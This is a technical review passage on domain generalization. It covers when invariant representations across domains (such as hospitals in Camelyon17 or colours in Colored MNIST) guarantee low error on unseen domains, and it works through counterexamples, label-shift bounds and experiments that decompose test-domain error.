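The published condition is slightly too weak for this proof. It requires a classifier that has the lowest possible error on all domains pooled and makes no errors on the test domains, but it allows errors on the training domains. Suppose z is +1 or −1 equally often in every domain, and the label always equals z in the test domain but only 90% of the time in the training domains. Marginal invariance holds, and the best common classifier, which predicts z, is perfect on the test domain. But among examples labeled +1, z is +1 in 100% of cases in the test domain and 90% in the training domains, so class-conditional invariance fails. Requiring the common classifier to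 be perfect on the training domains as well fixes the proposition.

The other proposition is that class-conditional invariance across all domains, together with zero training error, gives zero test-domain error. Under this invariance, tumour patches at the new hospital have the same distribution of representations as tumour patches at a training hospital. The trained classifier labels all the training hospital's tumour patches correctly, so it must also label all the new hospital's tumour patches correctly. The same goes for healthy patches. This argument needs no separate assumption about λ, which is an advantage of class-conditional invariance over marginal invariance.

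Galstyan and colleagues assume no label shift for both propositions. Marginal invariance needs this assumption because it conflicts with accurate classification under label shift. With class-conditional invariance, label shift does no harm if the training error is zero for every class, but otherwise it can change the overall error. For example, a classifier that misses 10% of tumour patches and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones has an error of 6% when half the patches contain tumour, and 9.2% when 90% do.

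Both propositions also require the distributions to be exactly equal, and a low probe score doesn't establish that. For class-conditional invariance, a low score does still guarantee something. With one training hospital, one new hospital, balanced classes and a linear label classifier, the error at the new hospital can exceed the training error by at most 2 · d2′, because the label classifier can itself serve as a domain probe. If the training error is 0.04 and d2′ is 0.05, the error at the new hospital is at most 0.14. But anyone with the labelled patches needed for d2′ can measure that error directly. d0′ gives no such guarantee.

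### When matching the training domains is enough

The strongest positive result closes this gap for one model of the data. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) consider the H-divergence bounds vacuous in modern settings and instead ask how many training domains a method needs to find the features that stay invariant in new domains.

In this model, each example has a few invariant features and d_s spurious features. Within each class, the invariant features have the same distribution in every domain, while the means and covariances of the spurious features change from domain to domain. The learner sees only a linear mixture of all the features. The test domains reverse the sign of the spurious means, so a classifier that relies on those features fails badly.

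Their algorithm divides the training domains into groups. It keeps as many dimensions as it can while making the class-conditional covariances match across the first group, and discards the rest. It then repeats this with each new group on the remaining dimensions. A combination of spurious features may match across one group by accident, but is unlikely to match again across the next. With high probability, the algorithm discards only spurious dimensions and ends with the best classifier that uses invariant features alone. The number of domains it needs grows roughly with the logarithm of d_s, the number of spurious features, so doubling d_s adds only a few domains.

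Ordinary training does much worse in the same model. In some cases with d_s or fewer training domains, every linear classifier above a certain training accuracy is wrong on at least half the examples in every test domain. That accuracy is often only slightly better than chance. Invariant risk minimization can also fail with that few domains.

This proves that matching representations across training domains can work where ordinary training fails. However, the proof covers class-conditional matching and assumes unlimited data from each domain, a known number of invariant features and some randomness in the spurious covariances. The algorithm matches fresh groups of domains, whereas penalties such as DeepCORAL's match all the training domains at once. The proof depends on these fresh groups, and each needs at least two domains. Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, enough for only one group.

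## The case that invariance is neither sufficient nor necessary

Most objections to invariance start from the joint optimal error λ, which can rise unnoticed as a network makes its representations more alike across domains. A perfectly invariant representation can still give a high error on new data, while one that encodes the domain of every example can give no errors.

### Perfect invariance with a high target error

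The simplest counterexample is the constant map, the fully collapsed representation described earlier. If half the patches at each hospital contain tumour, every classifier built on this map is wrong half the time at both, so λ is 1. This is a weak objection, as Zhao and colleagues concede, because the source error is also high and anyone who checks it will reject the map. A serious counterexample needs an invariant representation with a low source error.

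They construct one with a single input, x. Source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. Target inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. One rule fits both domains perfectly: answer 1 if x is between −1/2 and 3/2. Now take this feature extractor:

g(x) = x + 1 if x ≤ 0, and g(x) = x − 1 if x > 0.

Both domains now lie evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can beat chance. But the source label is 1 when z is above 1/2, and the target label is 1 when z is below 1/2. For example, the source input −0.2 (label 1) and the target input 1.8 (label 0) both become 0.8. Whatever a classifier answers at a given z, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

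ε_S + ε_T = 1

for every classifier. One that is wrong on 5% of the source is wrong on 95% of the target, and further training on the source makes the target error worse.

The bound still holds. Let H contain the classifiers that output 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. Before the map, λ is 0 and half the divergence is 1, because two such classifiers can disagree on the whole source domain and nowhere in the target. After the map, half the divergence is 0 and λ is 1. In both cases, the bound for a classifier with no source errors is a target error of at most 1, which is true of any classifier. The map has moved the problem from the divergence, which can be estimated from unlabelled data, to λ, which can't be estimated without target labels.

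The map also increases the actual error on the target. Any interval rule with no source errors misclassifies at most half the target on the original inputs, but after the map, any classifier with no source errors misclassifies all of it.

A slightly different map, which flips the target inputs as well as shifting them (g(x) = 2 − x for x > 0), also spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, but makes their labels agree. Both maps are perfectly invariant and allow zero source error, so the labelled source data and unlabelled target data can't be used to tell which is better. The class-conditional score d2′ would show that the first map is bad, because a threshold at 1/2 perfectly separates the domains within each class, but computing it requires target labels.

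In domain generalization, researchers have labels for all the training domains. If a network aligned one training hospital's healthy patches with another's tumour patches, the training error would be high and researchers would notice. But the network could still map an unseen hospital's healthy patches to where it maps the training hospitals' tumour patches, and the training error would not reveal this.

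### Two features that look equally good

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a less contrived example, in which the feature extractor only has to pick one of two input variables. Inputs are points in a square centred on the origin. Source points fill the upper left and lower right quadrants, and target points fill the other two. The label is 1 in the upper half of the square and 0 in the lower half.

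| Quadrant | Domain | Label | Answer of "1 if the first coordinate is negative" | Answer of "1 if the second coordinate is positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Source | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower right | Source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | Target | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower left | Target | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(The published example has slips in one index and in the direction of a threshold, but the quadrants settle what it must be.)

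Each coordinate alone is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 in both domains, so each is a perfectly invariant representation. Each also allows zero source error. But on target points, the rule that uses the first coordinate is always wrong, and the rule that uses the second is always right. λ is 1 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second.

This goes further than the one-dimensional example. One of the only two candidates here is a good invariant representation, and the label depends on the input in the same way in both domains. Even so, a learner with labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target data has no basis for choosing between the candidates.

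Johansson and colleagues take the example to show that no method can succeed here without further assumptions, so the problem is not unique to invariance. Ordinary training also fails. By symmetry, a linear classifier trained on both coordinates would give them equal weight and predict 1 when the second is larger than the first. It would make no errors on the source but misclassify half the target. Requiring an invariant coordinate changes the target error from 50% to either 0% or 100%, and the invariance score is the same in both cases.

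### What a representation throws away

In both examples the trouble comes from merging inputs that have different labels. The probability of a label given a representation is an average over all the inputs that the network maps to it:

p_T(y | z) = ∫ p(y | x) p_T(x) dx / ∫ p_T(x) dx,

where both integrals run over the inputs x with g(x) = z. Even if p(y | x) is the same in both domains, the weights p_T(x) differ from p_S(x), so the averages can differ. In the square, a first coordinate of −0.5 comes only from points with label 1 in the source and only from points with label 0 in the target.

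Johansson and colleagues call the resulting extra error the excess target information loss, η. It is the classifier's target error minus the error it would have if target labels followed p_S(y | z). For the bad rule in the square, η is 1 − 0 = 1. If the map is invertible, each z comes from a single x, so nothing is averaged and η is zero. But an invertible map can't make non-overlapping domains overlap, which is often the purpose of alignment. Johansson and colleagues also prove that restricting a learner to classifiers that use one fixed representation can never raise the divergence or lower λ. Methods that minimize the source error and the divergence therefore need not minimize the bound. As one remedy, they suggest also training the network to reconstruct its input from z, which should keep the map close to invertible, but they only conjecture that this keeps η small.

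Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, put a price on the lost information. They consider a strict form of invariance, in which the joint distribution of representation and label is the same in every training domain. Compared with using the full inputs, the lowest achievable loss, summed over the training domains, then rises by at least

Σᵢ [I(Xᵢ; Y) − minⱼ I(Xⱼ; Y)],

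where I(Xᵢ; Y) is the mutual information between inputs and labels in domain i, a measure of how much the images reveal about the label. The reason is easy to see with error rates. Imagine that the best possible classifier is wrong on 5% of patches at two hospitals and on 20% at a third, which has a poor scanner. Under strict invariance, any classifier has the same error at all three. It can't get below 20% at the third hospital, so it can't get below 20% anywhere, and the lowest average error doubles from 10% to 20%.

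Long and colleagues prove a similar result for the target domain. Let Q be the output of an earlier layer and Z the invariant representation computed from it. The lowest achievable target loss is higher with Z than with Q by at least I_T(Q; Y | Z), the information about target-domain labels that is in Q but not in Z.

The result on the target is less damaging than it sounds, because it compares the best possible classifiers rather than the ones that training produces. In the toy problem with shapes and colours, someone who knew that colour usually contradicts the label in the test domain could predict the opposite of the label the colour indicates and be right 90% of the time, so by this measure dropping the colour loses useful information. But a network trained on the other two domains would predict the label the colour indicates, and do far worse than with shape alone. Discarding information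 about the target is harmless, and even helpful, if training on the other domains would lead the network to use it wrongly.

### Different class frequencies

The examples of Zhao and Johansson have balanced classes. For label shift, where marginal invariance conflicts with accuracy, Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that covers any feature extractor and any classifier:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T)]².

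It holds when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the representations. The distance d_JS is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between distributions P and Q is D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2 and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log(P/M).

Zhao and colleagues give 1 as the maximum of this divergence, so the logarithm must have base 2. (With natural logarithms the maximum is about 0.69.)

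If 50% of patches contain tumour at one hospital and 90% do at another, then M, the average of the two label distributions, is 70% tumour and 30% healthy. The two KL terms are 0.126 and 0.168, and their average is 0.147. Under perfect invariance, the distance between the two hospitals' feature distributions is zero, so the errors at the two hospitals must add up to at least 0.147/2, or about 0.073.

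The true minimum is much higher and follows from an intermediate step in the same proof. If the representations have the same distribution at both hospitals, a classifier must flag the same share q of patches as tumour at both. Its error is at least |q − 0.5| at the first hospital and at least |q − 0.9| at the second, so the two errors sum to at least 0.4. A network that makes no errors at the first hospital flags half the patches at the second, so at least 40% of all patches there are tumours that it misses.

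The same reasoning covers imperfect invariance. The share of patches that a linear label classifier flags can differ between two hospitals by at most twice the score of the best linear domain probe. The classifier's error rates at the two hospitals therefore add up to at least 0.4 minus twice the score, so a network with no errors at either hospital must have a score of at least 0.20. Under label shift, then, an accurate network leaves the domains somewhat distinguishable, and a penalty that removes this distinguishability reduces accuracy. Johansson and colleagues saw this with real digits, where domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as they removed more classes from the target.

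### Two repairs for label shift

In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) replace marginal invariance with a condition they call generalized label shift. It requires class-conditional invariance between source and target, meaning that p(z | y) is the same in both. To aim for this without target labels, they reweight the source examples so that each class is as common as in the target, then match the overall distributions. With the two hospitals above, tumour patches from the first get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and healthy ones get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

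They estimate the target class frequencies from the network's predictions. Suppose the network flags 97% of tumour patches and 5% of healthy ones at the first hospital, and 87.8% of all patches at the second. If the first two rates are the same at the second hospital, its tumour share π satisfies 0.97π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.878, so π is 0.9.

Under generalized label shift, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the source error on the worst class. If the network misses 3% of tumours and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patches in the source, the sum is at most 10%, whatever the class frequencies in the target. A constant map also satisfies generalized label shift, but it gets one class entirely wrong, so the bound is 200% and guarantees nothing. Reweighting raised the accuracy of domain-adversarial training by 9.3 points on digit tasks with subsampled classes, comparing each run at its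 best test accuracy.

Reweighting doesn't help with the one-dimensional example. The classes are balanced there, so every weight is 1 and the domains still match perfectly, with zero source error and 100% target error. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the reweighted distributions is enough if the representation space splits into one region per class, each containing all the examples of its class from both domains. In the one-dimensional example, the two classes' regions are swapped between source and target. Checking the condition on regions requires target labels, and estimating the weights requires unlabelled target data. Domain generalization allows neither, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues leave that setting to future work.

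*Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2019) uses only the training domains. One of its datasets contains phone-sensor recordings of people's movements, with one domain per person. Some unathletic participants avoided jogging and climbing stairs, so knowing the activity helps identify the person. PACS has the same problem, because people are much more common among its photographs than among its sketches.

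They ask how invariant a representation can be without any loss of accuracy. They measure invariance by the conditional entropy H(d | z), the uncertainty about the domain d that remains once z is known. For any representation,

H(d | z) ≤ H(d, y | z) = H(y | z) + H(d | z, y) ≤ H(y | z) + H(d | y).

If z determines the label, H(y | z) is zero, so H(d | z) can be at most H(d | y). Akuzawa and colleagues call this maximum *accuracy-constrained domain invariance*. A representation that reaches it contains exactly as much information about the domain as the label does. With equal numbers of patches from the two hospitals, H(d) is 1 bit and H(d | y) is 0.853 bits, so a representation that determines the label must keep at least 0.147 bits of information about the hospital. This is the same Jensen-Shannon divergence that appears in the lower bound.

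Their adversarial method trains the feature extractor to make the domain classifier's output match p(d | y) rather than be uninformative. For a tumour patch, the target output is 36% for the first hospital and 64% for the second. For a healthy patch, it is 83% and 17%. On PACS, with an older network, average accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training, at 68.0% against 67.4%.

The two repairs are closely related. If z determines y and H(d | z) equals H(d | y), then z contains no information about the domain beyond what y contains, which is class-conditional invariance. Both repairs replace the wrong kind of invariance with a better one, but neither provides a way to confirm that the better kind extends to an unseen domain.

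### Low error without invariance

Invariance isn't necessary either. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab illustrate this with an example in which a straight line easily separates two domains from each other, yet the same boundary separates the classes in both.

Suppose, for example, that a representation has two features. The first is +1 for tumour and −1 for healthy tissue. The second records the stain and is −3 at hospital A and +3 at hospital B. A linear probe identifies the hospital every time, even within a class, so the marginal and class-conditional invariance scores are both as bad as possible. But a classifier that uses only the first feature makes no errors at either hospital, or at any other where that feature has the same meaning. Half the divergence is 1, so the bound is useless here, even though λ and the actual error are both zero.

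The stain can still cause errors. Suppose the trained classifier adds 0.2 times the stain feature to the first feature and flags a patch if the sum is positive. At hospitals A and B, the stain shifts the sum by 0.6 in one direction or the other, too little to change any answer. At a new hospital with a stain value of +6, the shift is 1.2, so the classifier flags every healthy patch. If half the patches are healthy, the error rises from 0 to 50%. A network without the stain feature could not have failed in this way. The error depends on how much the label classifier relies on the stain, which a domain probe doesn't measure.

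Johansson and colleagues propose a less demanding condition than equal distributions: the source should contain enough examples of everything that occurs in the target. Let B be the set of representations whose density is below a small threshold ε in the source and at least as high in the target as in the source. Their *support sufficiency divergence* is

d_supp = P_T(B) − P_S(B),

the extra share of target examples in regions that the source barely covers.

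It can rank domains in the opposite order from a domain probe. In the table, z records only the stain type, and ε is 0.1.

| Source shares (pale, dark, new stain) | Target shares | Score of the best domain probe | Support divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20%, 0% | 20%, 80%, 0% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The first pair of domains is easy to tell apart, but the source has examples of every stain in the target. If the network is wrong on 2% of pale patches and 10% of dark ones in both domains, the target error is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.084. We can calculate this from source labels and the target's stain frequencies. The second pair looks almost invariant, but a tenth of the target is new to the network, which could misclassify all of it. Johansson and colleagues give a similar pair of examples, in which MMD is smaller for the one where the source doesn't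 cover all of the target.

Their bound on the target error is the sum of the reweighted source error, the support divergence (multiplied by the largest possible loss) and η. Estimating η still requires target labels, so the new measure doesn't solve the problem that made the old one fail. Overlap isn't necessary either, because one classifier works for both hospitals A and B in the two-feature example even though they don't overlap at all.

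### Does alignment break a necessary condition?

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue that methods built on invariance so often fail to beat ordinary training because alignment pursues a condition that is sufficient for generalization but cannot be verified with few training domains. They add that pursuing this condition can violate another that is necessary for generalization.

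In their model, every image results from causal features, which determine the label up to chance, and environmental features, which vary with the domain. For tumour slides these might be the shapes of cells and the stain. A classifier generalizes, in their sense, if it has the lowest possible loss in every domain, seen or unseen. It follows that

- the classifier must have the lowest possible loss in every training domain (necessary);
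- the representation must keep all the information in the image about the invariant, causal part (necessary);
- a classifier that meets the first condition generalizes if its representation depends on the causal features alone, provided the training domains together cover every value of those features (sufficient).

A domain probe's score doesn't show whether a representation meets the sufficient condition of Vuong and colleagues. In the toy problem, the colour representation has the same distribution in every domain, so a probe would score no better than chance, but the representation contains nothing causal and fails the condition. A representation that keeps only the shape can meet the condition even if some shapes are more common in one domain than in another, in which case a probe would beat chance.

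They state, without a proof in the body of the paper, that one cannot verify the sufficient condition from limited training domains. The square with four quadrants makes this believable, since two invariant coordinates fit all the available data but only one is causal. But Chen and colleagues proved that in their linear model a modest number of training domains is enough to find the invariant features, so the claim depends on the number of domains and the assumptions about them.

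The claim that alignment breaks a necessary condition is broader than the evidence for it. Vuong and colleagues rely on a version of the lower bound under label shift, which shows that if class frequencies differ between training domains, strong alignment must raise the loss in at least one of them. This argument doesn't apply to Camelyon17, whose classes are balanced. The example of the hospital with the poor scanner shows that strict invariance can raise the training loss without label shift, but that example requires domains of unequal difficulty. In both cases the training error rises, so researchers can see the problem and weaken the penalty.

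Their experiments don't settle the matter. They propose a method that aligns examples only within groups that have similar predicted labels, which removes the conflict with label shift. It averaged 64.6% accuracy over five benchmarks, against 63.3% for ordinary training and 62.6% for domain-adversarial training. On VLCS it reached 76.4%, below the 78.6% for domain-adversarial training, although the paper describes it as better than all baselines on every dataset. Higher accuracy on unseen domains also doesn't show which condition, if any, the weaker methods broke.

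The first necessary condition also depends on the model of the data. Vuong and colleagues assume that once the causal features are known, the rest of the image gives no further information about the label. This assumption fails for the red and green digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, because colour follows the recorded label, including its deliberate errors, and so improves predictions in both training domains even when the digit is known. A network therefore has to give up training accuracy to generalize on these data. With a quarter of the labels wrong, a network that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy in any domain, well below what ordinary training achieved on the training domains, but it would keep that 75% in the test domain, where the accuracy of ordinary training collapsed.

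## Invariance and test-domain error over the course of training

The counterexamples above use hand-designed representations. Real networks may behave differently, so it helps to measure both invariance and error during actual training runs. Galstyan and colleagues did this for coloured digits and tumour patches, computing domain distinguishability and the error on an unseen domain at successive checkpoints. They also split the error into four parts to see which kind of mistake was changing.

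### Four parts of the error

Freeze the trained feature extractor and consider only linear classifiers on top of it. Let w be the classifier that training produced, err_train its average error over the training domains, and err_new the average error over the unseen ones. Galstyan and colleagues define four errors:

- e0′ = err_train(w), the trained classifier's error on the training domains.
- e1′ = min over w′ of err_new(w′), the lowest error that any linear classifier can reach on the unseen domains, even one fitted to their labels.
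- e2′ = err_new(w̃), where w̃ is the single classifier with the lowest average error over all the domains, training and unseen.
- e3′ = err_new(w), the ordinary test-domain error.

The four parts are the steps from each error to the next:

e3′ = e0′ + (e1′ − e0′) + (e2′ − e1′) + (e3′ − e2′) = e0 + e1 + e2 + e3.

The first part, e0, is error from underfitting the training data. The second, e1, is error from inseparability, which means that classes in the unseen domains overlap in the representation, so no linear classifier can separate them. The third, e2, is error from misalignment, which means that some classifier works well on the unseen domains but none works well on both the unseen and training domains. The last, e3, is the error that remains when a classifier that works well on both exists but training produced a different one.

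Suppose a network has the same error at a new hospital early and late in training.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Training error, e0′ | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Best classifier for the new hospital, e1′ | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Best shared classifier, e2′ | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Test-domain error, e3′ | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Parts e0, e1, e2, e3 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.16, 0.02, 0.03 |

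At the early checkpoint, a better classifier on the same features would cut the error from 0.22 to 0.12. At the late checkpoint, the features themselves prevent any linear classifier from getting below 0.17.

The parts are easiest to interpret when none is negative. e2 never is, because e1′ is a minimum. e3 can't be negative either if w has the lowest training error possible on these features. If w also beat w̃ on the unseen domains, it would beat w̃ over all the domains together, which contradicts the choice of w̃. (Networks minimize a smooth substitute for the error rate, so this holds only roughly in practice.)

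The guarantee for e1 is weaker. Galstyan and colleagues prove that it is non-negative on average over random splits into training and unseen domains, provided the two groups are the same size and training finds the best possible network. Their experiments use three training domains and one unseen domain at a time. Data from one hospital is easier to separate with one line than data from three, so this design should make e1 too small.

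### Reading the parts alongside the probe scores

The parts are more useful when read alongside the domain probe scores: d0′ for the training domains alone, d1′ for training and unseen domains together, and d2′ for the same comparison within each class. Three cases from earlier sections and one new case show different ways a network can fail.

| Representation | e0 | e1 | e2 | e3 | What domain probes find |
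|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Normal at the training hospitals, but all patches from the new one land among healthy patches | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Nothing among training hospitals; the new one stands out |
| Colour alone, in the toy problem | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0 | Nothing, except within each class |
| Tumour and stain, with a classifier that leans on the stain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Every domain, perfectly |

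In the colour row, e0′ is 0.15 because colour disagrees with the label in 10% of examples in one training domain and 20% in the other. In the test domain it disagrees in 90%, so a classifier that reverses the relationship is wrong on only 10%, and e1′ is 0.10. Colour agrees with the label 60% of the time on average across the three domains, so the best shared classifier predicts from colour and misclassifies 90% of the test domain, as does the trained classifier.

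d0′ is zero in the first three rows, although the failures have nothing in common. It is at its maximum in the last row, where the features are excellent and a different linear classifier would remove every error. Someone who had only d0′ would rank these networks badly. The parts do tell them apart, but computing e1′, e2′ and e3′ requires labels from the unseen domain, so the method can explain a failure and can't forecast one.

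### Coloured digits

These experiments use the version of Colored MNIST with new colours for each domain. Galstyan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for ten epochs (passes through the data) using ordinary training and several other methods, at penalty strengths from 0.1 to 15.

Every method made the training domains indistinguishable, even ordinary training, which has no penalty. A network that fits its training labels well tends to map all examples of a digit close together, whatever their colour, and this is enough for invariance when class frequencies are equal. The unseen domain, however, stayed easy to tell from the training domains, and the error on it was usually above 0.8. Almost all of this error came from misalignment or a badly chosen classifier. Both e0 and e1 were close to zero, so the digits in new colours were still separable from one another, but the network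 mapped them to regions that its classifier assigned to the wrong digits.

How bad an error of 0.8 is depends on the number of classes, which the paper describes inconsistently. The main text describes three colours per domain, one for each digit, which suggests the three digits of the group's 2020 dataset. But the legend of a plot in the appendix lists all ten digits, and the discussion mentions the digit 1, which the 2020 dataset leaves out. Guessing would give an error of 0.67 with three classes and 0.9 with ten. With ten, an error somewhat above 0.8 is slightly better than guessing, which is about what one would expect from a network that relies mainly on colour and is tested on colours that were not in its training data. With three, it would be worse than guessing, and the network would have to confuse the digits systematically, so ten seems more likely.

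d0′ was near zero for nearly every network, so it could not distinguish those that generalized well from those that did not. d1′ did better. Its correlation with error on the unseen domain was 0.4 to 0.5, which accounts for at most a quarter of the variance. This is a real association, subject to the earlier caution about pooled checkpoints.

The HSIC penalty was the exception. At a strength of about 1, the invariance extended to the unseen domain, where the error was 0.09. The training error was also 0.09, so underfitting accounted for all of the test-domain error and the other three parts summed to zero. The penalty somewhat reduced accuracy on the training domains, where other methods made almost no errors, but greatly improved it on new colours. This is the clearest case in the paper of invariance accompanying generalization. Even here, finding the right strength required labelled data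 from another unseen domain.

Galstyan and colleagues trained residual networks of increasing width with the HSIC penalty at strength 1. The wider networks fitted the training data better and were less invariant between training and unseen domains.

With a weaker HSIC penalty of 0.1, the total test-domain error stayed above 0.7 throughout training, but its makeup changed. At first, nearly all of it was underfitting, because the network had not learned the training domains either. As training went on, underfitting shrank and the other three parts grew to replace it. The total error alone does not show that the network was learning rules that worked for the training colours and failed for new ones.

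### Two phases in the three-digit runs

In one run from Galstyan and colleagues (2020), the same penalty first succeeds and then fails. They trained for 100 epochs on the digits 5, 6 and 9, with two training colours per digit. They tracked accuracy on images with the training colours, on images with new colours, and on an adversarial set that assigned the training colours to the wrong digits.

In the first phase, accuracy rose to as much as 95% on all three sets and stayed there for a while. In the second, accuracy rose to 100% on the training colours and fell on the other two sets. Stronger penalties and lower learning rates lengthened the first phase. With a penalty strength above 10 and the lower learning rate, the second phase did not start within the 100 epochs.

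So there was a good point at which to stop training, but results on the training domains did not show when it was. The checkpoint with the best accuracy on the training colours scored 100% there, 79.8% on new colours and 34.3% on the adversarial set. When Galstyan and colleagues instead chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on the new colours, it scored about 96% on all three sets.

In one variant of the method, which penalizes the dependence between representation and colour without taking the label into account, the reported penalty term rose towards the end of the first phase and then slowly fell in the second. By this measure, the network became less dependent on colour during the phase in which it got worse on new colours. This evidence is limited because each training colour belongs to a single digit, so a representation that reveals the digit also reveals something about the colour,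 and the term partly measures how well the network classifies. Still, the point of lowest measured dependence would not have been a reliable guide to when to stop training.

### Why alignment of the training domains can stall

Sicilia and colleagues give a theoretical reason why increasing invariance among training domains may stop helping. One term in the mixture bound described earlier is the divergence from the unseen domain to the nearest mixture of training domains. They show that the bound also holds if a larger set of reference distributions replaces the mixtures. This set can include every distribution whose divergence from each training domain is at most δ, the largest divergence between any two training domains.

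This set changes during training. Sicilia and colleagues prove, for two domains and under smoothness assumptions, that a small enough gradient step on a divergence penalty reduces the divergence. The set shrinks as δ shrinks, and the unseen domain may end up outside it.

Suppose the training hospitals have a divergence of δ = 0.6 from one another, on a scale that ends at 2, and the new hospital has a divergence of 0.5 from each of them. The new hospital is inside the set, so its distance to the nearest reference is zero, and the two divergence terms contribute ½ · 0 + ½ · 0.6 = 0.30 to the bound. If training reduces δ to 0.2 while the new hospital's divergence from each training hospital stays at 0.5, the triangle inequality puts the nearest reference at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 away, and the terms contribute at least ½ · 0.3 + ½ · 0.2 = 0.25. Reducing δ to zero gives ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0, which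 is again 0.25.

The bound therefore improves only until the training domains are about as close to one another as the new domain is to them. After that, d0′ can keep falling without improving the bound, unless the same training also brings the new domain closer to the training domains. Most methods seem to have reached this point on the coloured digits.

### Tumour patches

On Camelyon17, Galstyan and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, for ten epochs with each method. The unseen hospital was about as hard to distinguish from the training hospitals as those were from one another, so invariance did extend to it. The explanation for the failure on coloured digits therefore doesn't apply here.

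Greater invariance did not lead to better generalization. Across checkpoints, d1′ did not correlate with error at the unseen hospital. In networks that performed well, the largest part of the error was inseparability, which the design is expected to understate. Inseparability also varied widely between epochs and between random seeds. Three DeepCORAL runs that differed only in the seed all became more invariant over training, but none generalized better as a result.

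The paper uses two unseen hospitals, one for validation and one for testing. Test data is usually left alone until the end, but Galstyan and colleagues openly broke this rule to compare the two hospitals. In the first epochs, the hospitals were easy to distinguish and inseparability was fairly stable. Misalignment and the choice of classifier also contributed to the error, and the choice of classifier was the largest part at the test hospital. After a few epochs, the representations became more invariant and inseparability began to vary widely. Ordinary training, with no invariance penalty, followed the same course.

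This suggests why total error and distinguishability were uncorrelated. As the domains merge, a classifier that suits the training hospitals is more likely to suit the new one, so e2 and e3 can fall. But the network may merge the domains by discarding detail needed to recognise tumours at the new hospital, which raises e1. The two effects can cancel in the total, as in the table of early and late checkpoints above. The published curves fit this account, but Galstyan and colleagues don't report the correlation between d1′ and each part of the error, which would test it directly.

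These data also limit how well any score could have done. Galstyan and colleagues found essentially no correlation between accuracy at the validation hospital and accuracy at the test hospital across checkpoints. d0′ gives each checkpoint one number, which is the same for both hospitals. When two errors are uncorrelated, the squared correlations of any one number with them sum to at most 1, so no such number could have a correlation above 0.71 with both. On coloured digits, the correlation between the two unseen domains was much higher for some methods, at 0.98 with the HSIC penalty and 0.80 with DeepCORAL, but only 0.31 with domain-adversarial training.

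The lack of correlation on Camelyon17 may thus reflect the dataset as much as any weakness of invariance as a predictor. If error changes differently at each new hospital during training, d0′ will predict it poorly, and so will accuracy on another held-out hospital. The result for d1′ is stronger evidence against invariance as a predictor, because d1′ uses images from the test hospital itself.

### Frozen features

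If growing invariance destroys useful detail, keeping the features fixed might help. Galstyan and colleagues took an existing ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs with BYOL, a method that learns features without labels. They froze it and trained only a linear classifier on top. These features make the hospitals easy to tell apart, much as the features in the first epochs of normal training do.

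| Training method | Features | Error at the validation hospital | Error at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Trained from scratch | 0.164 | 0.287 |
| Ordinary | Frozen BYOL | 0.138 | 0.077 |
| Ordinary, no weight decay | Frozen BYOL | 0.097 | 0.070 |
| Spectral decoupling | Frozen BYOL | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| GroupDRO | Frozen BYOL | 0.140 | 0.078 |
| Invariant risk minimization | Frozen BYOL | 0.147 | 0.081 |

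(Weight decay pulls the classifier's weights towards zero. Spectral decoupling penalizes large outputs, and GroupDRO minimizes the error on the worst training domain.)

At the test hospital, error fell from 0.287 to between 0.070 and 0.081. These features are far from invariant, so the result confirms on real data that low error on an unseen domain doesn't require invariance.

The five frozen rows allow a cleaner comparison than the one the paper makes. They share one set of features, so each domain probe gives all five the same score, yet their errors at the validation hospital range from 0.097 to 0.147. The difference comes entirely from the linear classifier, which the probes' measure of domain distinguishability does not cover.

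This comparison doesn't establish that avoiding invariance caused the improvement, because the network trained from scratch and the frozen one also differ in architecture, in pretraining and in how many weights training could change. ImageNet pretraining alone could account for much of the gain. A fairer test would take the same pretrained ResNet-50, let all its weights change during training, and check whether the error at new hospitals rose as the domains became harder to distinguish. The gain also depends heavily on the hospital. With ordinary training and the same weight decay, freezing removed 73% of the error at the test hospital but only 16% at the validation hospital, and two hospitals are too few to show which figure is typical.

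Galstyan and colleagues state in their abstract that invariance degrades the representations of unseen domains on Camelyon17, but in their discussion they call the causal link between invariance and poor representations unclear. The experiments support the more cautious statement. Both invariance and poor representations could result from something else, such as a network that becomes very confident on its training data and loses whatever detail that data doesn't require.

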